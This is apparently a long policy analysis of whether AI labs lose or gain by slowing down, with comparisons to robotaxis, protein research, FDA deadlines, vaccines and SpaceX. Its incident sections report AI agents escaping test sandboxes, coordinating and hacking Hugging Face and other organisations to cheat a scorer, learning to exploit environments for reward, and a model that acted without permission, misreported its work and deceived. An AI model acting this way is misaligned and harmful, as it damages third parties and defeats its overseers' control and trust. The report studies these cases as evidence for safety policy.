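A delay matters more when progress is faster, but how much more depends on how fast rivals are moving. At 1.9 times the old rate, six weeks of work produces as much progress as about 11 weeks used to. At 1.3 times the old rate, the equivalent is about eight weeks, and at three times it is 18. If a rival has sped up just as much, it also makes that progress in six weeks, so a complete six-week stop still shortens the leader's advantage by six weeks. If the rival is still moving at the old rate, the advantage ends up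 about 11 weeks shorter than if the leader had carried on. But the leader had been pulling away from that rival before it stopped, so it was in a better position to wait.

When progress compounds, a fixed delay leads to a growing gap in capability. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every year, and one of two equal developers stops completely for six weeks. When it starts again, it is behind by a little over six weeks' worth of progress at the original pace. The gap grows to about 12 weeks' worth after a year and 25 after two, even though the developer is still only six weeks behind on the calendar. This growth matters a great deal if a large lead in capability brings military power, but less if the main concern is how soon the follower can do the same things.

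The acceleration can compound only if AI is causing it, and METR thinks AI mostly is. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. It also saw no sign that a shortage of data, compute or ideas would halt progress within 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in the result.

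Staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Anyone who used the figure of 12 to argue that a week's delay now loses three months of work would be greatly exaggerating.

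Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that publishing the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His concern is reasonable in an industry where followers copy leaders, but withholding the evidence also means that Anthropic controls the best information about how much a delay would set it back.

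Faster research also makes haste more dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If AI also speeds up safety work, developers can get more of that work done in a six-week delay than they could have a year earlier.

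### What the 14-day wait costs

Researchers can keep using the previous model during Anthropic's 14-day wait, so the company loses only the additional work that the new model would have made possible. If research goes 10% faster with the new model, researchers could do in 12.7 days what takes 14 with the previous one, so the wait delays research by about 1.3 days.

| How much faster research is with the new model than with the old one | Research time lost in a 14-day wait |
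|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 days |
| 50% | 4.7 days |
| 100% | 7 days |

The delay recurs with each model that advances the frontier. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so new models may arrive every month or two. If each one triggered the two-week wait and made research 10% faster, Anthropic would lose one to two weeks a year. If each one doubled the speed of research, it would lose six to 12 weeks, but progress would then be so fast that two weeks of study would seem very little.

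Staff would also have to follow the rule. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work, and is therefore exempt, and which counts as capability work. A tool that helps researchers find errors in training code, for example, could serve both. If the company counts more work as safety, it loses less time to the wait, but the wait also does less to slow development.

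### Costs that fall when work runs in parallel

Many safety tasks take weeks but delay a release by much less. If a round of safety work takes six weeks and staff can do four weeks of it while the model is still training, the release slips by only two weeks. Doing the work in parallel saves calendar time but doesn't reduce the staff or compute it requires.

Outside evaluation can add almost no calendar time. METR spent its eleven weeks at Anthropic while the company kept training new models. Over one month, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were already using internally, so none of them had to delay a release for the study. But this kind of evaluation may find a danger only after staff have been working with the system for weeks.

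Developers can also begin testing before a model is finished. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run some safety tests on earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. If so, early testing saves weeks with little downside, but a last round of training can change how a model behaves. Repeating only the most important tests on the final version would catch some of those changes without starting the whole process again.

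Security work can be done alongside other research. Staff can repair internal systems and build restricted clusters while colleagues run small experiments, as Anthropic has been doing. Claude has also sped up Anthropic's work to replace outside software with more secure code of its own, so AI progress can shorten security delays even as it makes each week of delay matter more. But the protections have to be in place before the new model's weights exist, because a company cannot recover weights once someone has copied them.

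Some safety work can't run in parallel with development. Testers who need two months to discover what a finished model can do can't start until it is finished, and a staged release works only because most users have to wait. A developer under pressure could therefore save the most time, at the least risk, by starting security work and routine tests earlier and keeping the weeks before release for work that needs the final model.

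## What has haste cost AI developers?

OpenAI lost roughly three and a half to seven weeks of work on its most advanced models in 2026, after its AI agents broke out of their test environments. A loss that large could cancel the gain from a little haste. However, the published investigations give better evidence of missed warnings and patchy safeguards than of rushing. OpenAI also still released two flagship models within five months of the first attack.

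### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact through a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

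The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete, and they attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198.

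### How long OpenAI stopped

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. It then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and let each kind of work resume after a separate review. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

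The second pause came about three weeks later. On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access because of a configuration error. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

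During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

| Setback | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Between 20 July and 18 August | 2 weeks |
| Largest planned run on hold | Until 28 August | Up to 5.6 weeks, if the hold began on 20 July |
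| Second pause | 20 September to 1 October | 1.6 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | From October to 17 November | 2.4 to 6.7 weeks without the planned new model |

These figures overlap, so adding up the column would exaggerate the loss. The two pauses total 25 days. The total for the largest run could be as high as 50 days. Shelving the model delayed a product, but some of that delay may be due to the second pause.

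Even these totals are rough. Smaller training runs continued during the summer, so OpenAI didn't lose all the progress it would have made in those weeks. But it moved staff to security and alignment, and set aside the research model that had led the attack. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

### Was haste the cause?

A developer is clearly hasty if it skips a precaution to save time. By that standard, the case that OpenAI was hasty over the July attack is incomplete. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. After agents overloaded a shared service, OpenAI opened a security incident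 on 5 July. It rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations by 8 July, and the agents had a new message board that same day.

The restart looks the most like haste, because a longer investigation might have revealed what the agents were doing. But OpenAI says the people handling the incident did not know about the message board. It concedes that the early signs should have led to a faster response, but blames poor escalation rather than a deadline or a rival. The METR and Redwood investigators could not determine whether haste was the cause either, because their review left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response.

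OpenAI chose to monitor many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, which it considered riskier, but not these evaluations. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such a test. Testers had reduced the safeguards on purpose, to measure what the models could do. Reducing them was a misjudgement of risk, but it isn't evidence that anyone was trying to save time.

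There is better evidence for haste in a broader sense, meaning that OpenAI's models were improving faster than its safeguards. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, and sometimes earned rewards for it. OpenAI's remedy included "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead. So a developer can move too fast even if no employee knowingly skips a step.

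The configuration error behind the September incident could have happened in a slow project as well as a rushed one. The problems OpenAI found during the 11-day pause that followed are better evidence of haste. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws and more badly configured services. OpenAI had already tested its defences during the summer pause, so it may have resumed too early. But a longer pause might still have missed some weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found others in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review.

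GPT-6.1 Astra differs from the other cases because careful testing prevented its release. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and described a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. More alignment work during training might have avoided the problem. But a less careful company could have released the model on time, so the weeks of delay resulted partly from caution.

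### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. The company found the cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations in these cases were misconfigured. This shows that the tests were not checked properly, but it does not show that Anthropic rushed them to keep up with a competitor.

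Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by an outside company, and Google said Gemini had hacked into three companies in May. Amodei considers Anthropic's incidents less severe than OpenAI's, but thinks every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

These incidents at all four companies could mean that competition has made the companies hasty, or that cyber tests with very capable agents are easy to get wrong at any speed. Comparing these companies with a frontier developer under no competitive pressure would help show which explanation is right, but no such developer exists.

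### Two earlier releases

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the standard tests looked good and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

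OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. A short delay to investigate the testers' doubts could have prevented the episode, which makes it a fairly good example of haste, though OpenAI did not say that a rival had influenced its decision. Little time was directly lost, because engineers could return to the previous version within days. Before then, some users received answers that OpenAI said could encourage anger or impulsive actions.

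In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. The company apologised and blamed an update to the bot's instructions that had been live for 16 hours. Two months earlier, after another unwanted change to Grok's instructions, xAI had promised stricter review of such changes. The July update therefore suggests that xAI's checks were weak, though it doesn't show that the company was rushing.

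A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content over insults to the country's president, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. These actions brought xAI bad publicity and legal risk, but they did not delay its next model, Grok 4, which it launched the day after the worst posts.

### Could a steady pace match a sprint?

In his analysis for Forethought, Parrack compares AI developers to runners in a long race, who may finish sooner if they don't start too fast. By his count, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. He argues that if a steadier pace avoids such setbacks, it might not slow the United States at all, and could even be faster than rushing.

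Suppose one developer works fast but loses 25 days a year to setbacks, while another works more slowly and loses none. They make equal progress over the year if the slower developer's daily pace is about 7% lower. If the faster developer loses 50 days, the slower one can work at a pace about 14% lower and still keep up.

Avoiding such setbacks would save enough time to make up for some careful methods but not others. A six-week delay like the one Anthropic chose takes up about 12% of a year, so the time saved would roughly offset it only towards the upper end of the range. A big cut in research would lose much more time than it saved. Halving the research share delays progress by about four months in Gan's 18-month scenario, whereas setbacks at OpenAI's 2026 rate would delay a sprinter by only one to two and a half months over the same period.

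Monitoring is a more direct test of Parrack's idea, since it might have prevented the July attack. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Under Gan's square-root rule, monitoring all of a laboratory's research compute would slow research by about 9%. The summer's delays lasted between two and 5.6 weeks (4% to 11% of a year). So monitoring could make up for the time it takes by preventing one such delay a year, and it would easily do so if it covered only a modest part of the laboratory's compute.

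OpenAI would probably have lost some of this time anyway. It slowed down in the summer partly because Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber capability, and that possibility required stronger protection even without an accident. In September, its monitoring caught the problem within minutes, which limited the harm, but an 11-day pause still followed.

OpenAI also used the pauses to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring, which a careful developer would have had to do at some point too. The time lost to haste is therefore only what OpenAI would have saved by doing this work alongside training instead of stopping for it. That could be much less than the full 25 to 50 days, so Parrack's argument is plausible for precautions that take little time or effort, but it does not show that a large slowdown would save as much time as it takes.

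### OpenAI's releases after the attack

The strongest evidence against Parrack's view is that OpenAI kept releasing models quickly. It had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development, but launched the model on 3 September, less than two months after the attack. Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on extremely hard mathematics problems and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws.

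GPT-6 Astra did not lead on every measure. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, gave it 61 points on its general index, five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1 and no more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6.2 Astra followed within eleven weeks and, by OpenAI's figures, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's reported revenue also rose during this period.

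This record shows that a company can have serious accidents and remain near the front of the field. But GPT-6 Astra was already in development before the July attack, so its release is weak evidence of how much the pauses slowed later models. No one can know what OpenAI would have released by November if it had avoided both incidents.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that the extra safety work helped. On very hard or impossible cyber tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But in simulations run by Britain's AISI, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. If AISI's tests are the better guide, more accidents and pauses are likely.

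### Who paid for the accidents

OpenAI faced delays, paid for extra computing and had to repair its systems. Its agents had also broken into the company's own infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Its legal costs may grow, since Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in August and other states asked it to preserve documents.

Other organisations suffered as well. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents also took over a German software wiki and got into a non-public Australian Medicare statistics portal, among other targets. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Each had to find out what had happened and whether it needed to repair anything.

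Amodei considers the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack minimal. He worries much more about a similar but more capable swarm, which he thinks could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months.

A developer has a selfish reason to slow down only when haste hurts the developer itself. If a shortcut saves a company a month and causes a two-week pause, the company still comes out two weeks ahead, however much work it has made for others. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers can change that calculation by making the company pay for the harm, as David Sacks expects liability to do. In 2026, however, OpenAI's largest visible loss was time, most of it from delays it imposed on itself.

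## How have careful and hurried developers fared in other industries?

Waymo expanded its driverless taxis slowly and now runs a much larger service than Tesla, its best-known American rival. Uber and Cruise moved faster, and both gave up after serious accidents. These are too few companies to prove that caution made the difference. Studies of scientists and drug regulators better isolate the effect of time pressure, and they suggest that it lowers quality. But speed has done a lot of good where developers achieved it by spending more money, or where their failures did little harm and were easy to fix.

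### Self-driving cars

Driverless cars are the closest parallel to frontier AI. Several well-funded companies raced to build similar AI systems, and each had to decide when its system was safe enough for the public.

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009 and opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo (2023) announced that the company had driven its first million miles with no human driver and reported two collisions serious enough for a police report. The project took almost 14 years to get that far but has grown quickly since.

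| Date | Waymo's rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| September 2026 | 357,000 in California alone |

The 2023 and 2025 figures come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and the May 2024 and March 2026 figures come from Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. The last row uses state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that the service covered 14 cities by September 2026.

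Uber started its self-driving programme in 2015 and by early 2018 hoped to launch a commercial service within the year. The New York Times reported that its test cars in Arizona were struggling to go 13 miles before the safety driver had to step in. Waymo's cars in California averaged nearly 5,600 miles between interventions. Companies count interventions differently, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in how well the cars drove. Uber had also cut the staff in each test car from two people to one.

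In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. A second employee in the car might have seen Herzberg in time. Uber stopped road tests for nine months, and in December 2020 it announced a deal to transfer its self-driving business to a rival, Aurora.

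Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, is a fairer comparison because it competed with Waymo in the same city under the same rules. In August 2023, California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. Two months later, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The state suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. Insiders told the New York Times that the company had put speed ahead of safety and its chief executive wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

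Each of these accidents is weak evidence about how dangerous a company's cars were on average. Uber's cars had driven perhaps three million miles, and about 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet as safe as ordinary drivers would have had about a 4% chance of a fatal crash over that distance. In Cruise's case, a human driver caused the first collision, and the company's dealings with regulators may have hurt it as much as the car did. The investigations are better evidence of how haste causes harm, particularly in Uber's case, where the company had removed a precaution that could have saved Herzberg.

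### How safe is Waymo, and how does Tesla compare?

There is much more evidence on Waymo's safety. Waymo reports that it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than expected of human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death (about three instead of 58).

Waymo compiled these figures itself, but it used crash reports required by federal rules, and outside researchers can download the data. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the company acknowledges that its cars have not driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars stick to urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

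Waymo's careful expansion has not prevented every failure. In 2025 it recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software made them hit chains, gates and other barriers. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who had run into the road in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. CBS News reports both cases in *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Liberal.gr reports that federal agencies have also investigated how the cars behave around school buses.

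Tesla, by contrast, relies on cameras and has for years sold ordinary customers driving software that they must supervise. Much of the testing therefore happens in customers' cars. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted a million robotaxis by the following year. The service began in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the front seat of each car as a safety monitor. Tesla started running some cars without monitors in January 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxis Reportedly Involved In 14 Crash Incidents Since Launch*.

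By then, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin. The news site Electrek estimated Tesla's rate at one crash every 57,000 miles and Waymo's at one every 98,000. Tesla's own figure for the average American driver is one minor crash every 229,000 miles. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* concludes that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as people do.

This conclusion is too strong. By the same measure, Waymo would appear to crash more than twice as often as human drivers, although it injures far fewer people than they do. This is probably because robotaxi companies have to report even minor bumps, many of which human drivers never report. Fourteen crashes is also a small sample, consistent with a true rate anywhere from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, a range that just includes Waymo's rate.

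The later evidence is no more conclusive. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, but we can't calculate a crash rate without the number of miles driven. Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of Tesla, finds in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes involving Tesla's software have recently grown faster than the miles driven with it. But the share of those miles in cities, where driving is harder, also rose from 36% to 42%, which could explain some of the increase.

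Tesla's approach has not yet won it the robotaxi market. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a reporter in Dallas who needed nearly two hours for a trip that usually takes 20 minutes. If its cheaper cars prove safe enough, Tesla could still expand very quickly and overtake Waymo.

Waymo's success is only partial evidence for caution, because it started six years before Uber and had a much richer parent company. Google and its holding company, Alphabet, funded the project for 11 years before it took money from outside investors. The service is still not cheap to run. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. Still, the comparison shows that a developer can move slowly for more than a decade and lead its market, as long as someone keeps funding it.

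### What competition does to scientific work

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures the effect of racing on thousands of biologists' projects, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists who work out a protein's shape deposit it there, along with dates and measures of how well their model fits the experimental data. The archive therefore records how long teams spent on a project and how well they did it, separately from how important the protein was.

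The economists analysed 20,434 proteins whose shapes were new to the archive. They estimated each project's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, based on facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and how many papers had already discussed it. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th.

High-potential projects were about 60% more likely to involve two teams racing for the same protein. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, but the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the 24th percentile.

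Any extra difficulty in working on important proteins seems to explain little of the effect on quality. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which predicts difficulty well, reduced the effect by only a tenth. The effect also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, so it doesn't depend on careless people choosing fashionable topics.

Hill and Stein also had a comparison group, structural genomics consortia, which cared much less about being first. These publicly funded groups map many proteins for others to use, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. As a project's potential rose, quality fell much less in the consortia than in ordinary laboratories, which suggests that the difficulty of important proteins doesn't fully explain the decline. From this difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortens high-potential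 projects by more than four months and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider the quality figure conservative because the consortia may compete a little too.

The consortia spent slightly longer on important proteins, while ordinary laboratories rushed them. AI developers under competitive pressure may also be tempted to rush their most important models.

In an experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told a random half that a rival team was probably working on the same thing. Those told about a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks overall, and 5% to 10% fewer of the most important ones, such as repeating key experiments. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and they described what they would do rather than what they had done. But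 a larger survey of other sciences found similar results in most fields.

Even a modest reward for being first seems to make people rush. A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. AI companies compete for much more, so their incentive to rush is probably stronger, but they can also lose more from a bad product than a biologist can from a low-quality protein structure.

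Other teams usually improved the poor structures later, which limited the lasting damage. But it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down, because a better structure nearly always needs a new experiment, and repeating a typical one costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

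In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, charge drug companies fees. In return, the agency agreed to decide most applications by set deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

Compared with other drugs, those approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal figure runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

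FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that correcting them left the link no longer statistically significant. Carpenter and his colleagues revised their data and maintained that the pattern held. A later paper by Carpenter and others, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. Doubtful drugs may also take longer to review, so the drugs themselves, rather than the rush, could explain some of the difference. The study is suggestive, but weaker than Hill and Stein's, which has far more cases and a comparison group under less pressure.

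Slow drug approval also kills people. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews under the fee system saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner. They put the harm from drugs later withdrawn at 56,000 years of life, as an extreme upper limit. On those numbers, faster review was clearly worth it, even if the deadlines caused some mistakes.

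Both findings could be right. The 1992 law's fees paid for more reviewers, who could do the same work in less time, but its deadlines put pressure on reviewers to finish even when they still had doubts. A developer in a hurry can hire more reviewers without imposing such deadlines.

### Two vaccines made in a hurry

The history of vaccines shows the difference between speeding up development and removing checks. On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a trial of about 1.8 million children. The American government licensed it within hours. Summer, when polio spread fastest, was close, and the public was desperate for protection.

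The trial had proved that vaccine made and tested to the trial's standards was safe. During the trial, three laboratories tested each batch to make sure the virus in it was dead. After licensing, the government relied mainly on the manufacturers' own tests and didn't require them to report batches that failed. Cutter Laboratories, a Californian manufacturer, had repeatedly found live virus in its batches. A government scientist, Bernice Eddy, had also seen monkeys become paralysed after receiving Cutter's vaccine, but her warning didn't reach the committee that recommended the licence.

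Some batches that Cutter sold contained live virus. They caused about 40,000 mostly mild cases of polio, paralysed about 200 people and killed 10. The government suspended the whole vaccination programme in May and restarted it with stricter tests. Waiting would have done harm too, since polio was still paralysing thousands of Americans a year. But the missing checks would have taken weeks at most, and their absence delayed the programme anyway.

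The Covid-19 vaccines came much faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. Developers saved most of the time by overlapping steps they would normally take one after another. They prepared large trials while small ones were running, and manufacturers made millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed, its doses would be worthless. The American government took on much of that risk, spending more than $10 billion on several vaccines at once.

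COVID-19 vaccine developers still ran large trials. Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000, and half of each group received a placebo. The FDA also asked for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose, despite political pressure to move faster. More money could not shorten those two months, but it could make sure that doses were ready when they ended.

Regulators kept monitoring the vaccines after they came into use. In April 2021 American officials paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a rare blood-clotting disorder in nearly seven million doses, a rate far too low for a trial to detect reliably. Ten days later they allowed its use again, with a warning.

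Russia removed a check when it approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the large trial had begun. It announced that it was the first country to register a Covid-19 vaccine. The trial's reported results later indicated that the vaccine worked well, so the gamble seems to have succeeded medically. But Russia gained little from being first. Many people distrusted the vaccine, and the World Health Organization did not approve it for emergency use.

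AI developers can also spend money to save time, by hiring more testers, running safety work alongside training and paying for extra monitoring. Cutting the weeks that testers have with a finished model also saves time, but it removes a check, as licensing Cutter's vaccine without independent tests did. The comparison is imperfect because a vaccine trial measures a known disease in people who resemble future patients, while testers of a new AI model may not know what danger to look for.

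### When fast trial and error works

SpaceX is probably the best-known argument for moving fast. Its first three rockets failed between 2006 and 2008, and it crashed several boosters while learning to land them. It now reuses boosters routinely. Engineers learned things from those failures that years of analysis might not have revealed, and each test cost the company only hardware and money.

This approach works under three conditions:

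- **Contained:** the failure does little harm to anyone outside the project.
- **Visible:** the developer soon finds out that something has gone wrong, and preferably why.
- **Correctable:** the developer can repair the damage and fix the design before trying again.

An uncrewed rocket that explodes over an empty sea meets all three. The other cases meet them less well.

| Case | Contained? | Visible? | Correctable? |
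|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed rocket test | Mostly | Within seconds | Yes, by building another rocket |
| Rushed protein structure | Yes | Yes, from its quality scores | Usually, with a new experiment |
| Driverless car on a public road | No | Usually at once | The software is, but a death is not |
| Drug with a hidden side effect | No | Sometimes only after years | Only for future patients |
| Vaccine containing live virus | No | After days or weeks | Only for future patients |

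SpaceX itself changes its methods when these conditions don't hold. Before its Dragon capsule carried astronauts in 2020, the company flew it without a crew and tested its emergency escape system in flight, and NASA reviewed the results.

SpaceX has also misjudged how well it could contain a failure. In April 2023 it launched its Starship rocket from a pad without a water-cooled steel plate to protect the concrete. Musk explained that the plate had not been ready in time, and that the company had wrongly expected the concrete to survive one launch. The engines tore the pad apart and threw debris across the surrounding area. Starship next flew almost seven months later, after repairs and a federal investigation, although some of that time went into improving the rocket.

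Some AI failures meet the three conditions, such as the overly flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI reversed within days. Stolen model weights are different because nobody can get them back, and a misaligned system might hide its behaviour from its developers. So SpaceX's record supports quick experiments on weak or well-isolated models, but not the hurried release of a system whose failures could spread or stay hidden.

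Fast trial and error, like increasing capability in small steps, relies on frequent tests. It becomes reckless when the steps are so large, or come so quickly, that nobody has time to learn from the last one.

### The companies nobody remembers

Famous cases are a biased sample. SpaceX was almost out of money when its fourth rocket reached orbit in September 2008, after the first three had failed. If that launch had failed too, the company might now be an example of why rocket makers should test more before they fly. Other fast-moving companies probably took similar risks and disappeared, but few people study them.

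Careful companies that failed are even easier to forget because they may leave no accident behind. Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, never had an accident like Uber's or Cruise's, but it closed in 2022 when the two carmakers stopped funding it. If Alphabet had stopped funding Waymo that year, before Waymo's rapid growth, people might now cite Waymo as proof that careful development is too slow.

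A company can cut corners for years without hurting anyone, and nobody then investigates its methods. Lists of disasters therefore make haste look more dangerous than it usually is, while lists of successful start-ups make it look safer.

A fairer test would start with every company in a field and judge how careful each one was from documents written before anyone knew who would succeed. Golder and Tellis used much the same method to correct the record of market pioneers. Hill and Stein also mostly avoid the problem of studying only winners, because teams that lose a race for a protein usually still deposit their structure. Their study cannot include projects that scientists abandoned early, but it shows how racing affected both winners and losers.

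## Do safety-oriented methods keep up as AI systems grow more capable?

Some safety methods have kept up so far, but most of the evidence comes from small models and from failures that researchers already know how to measure. In experiments, weak systems usually fail to oversee much stronger ones, and nobody has proved mathematically that a frontier model is safe. The most encouraging recent result is that AI systems can now do some of the safety research.

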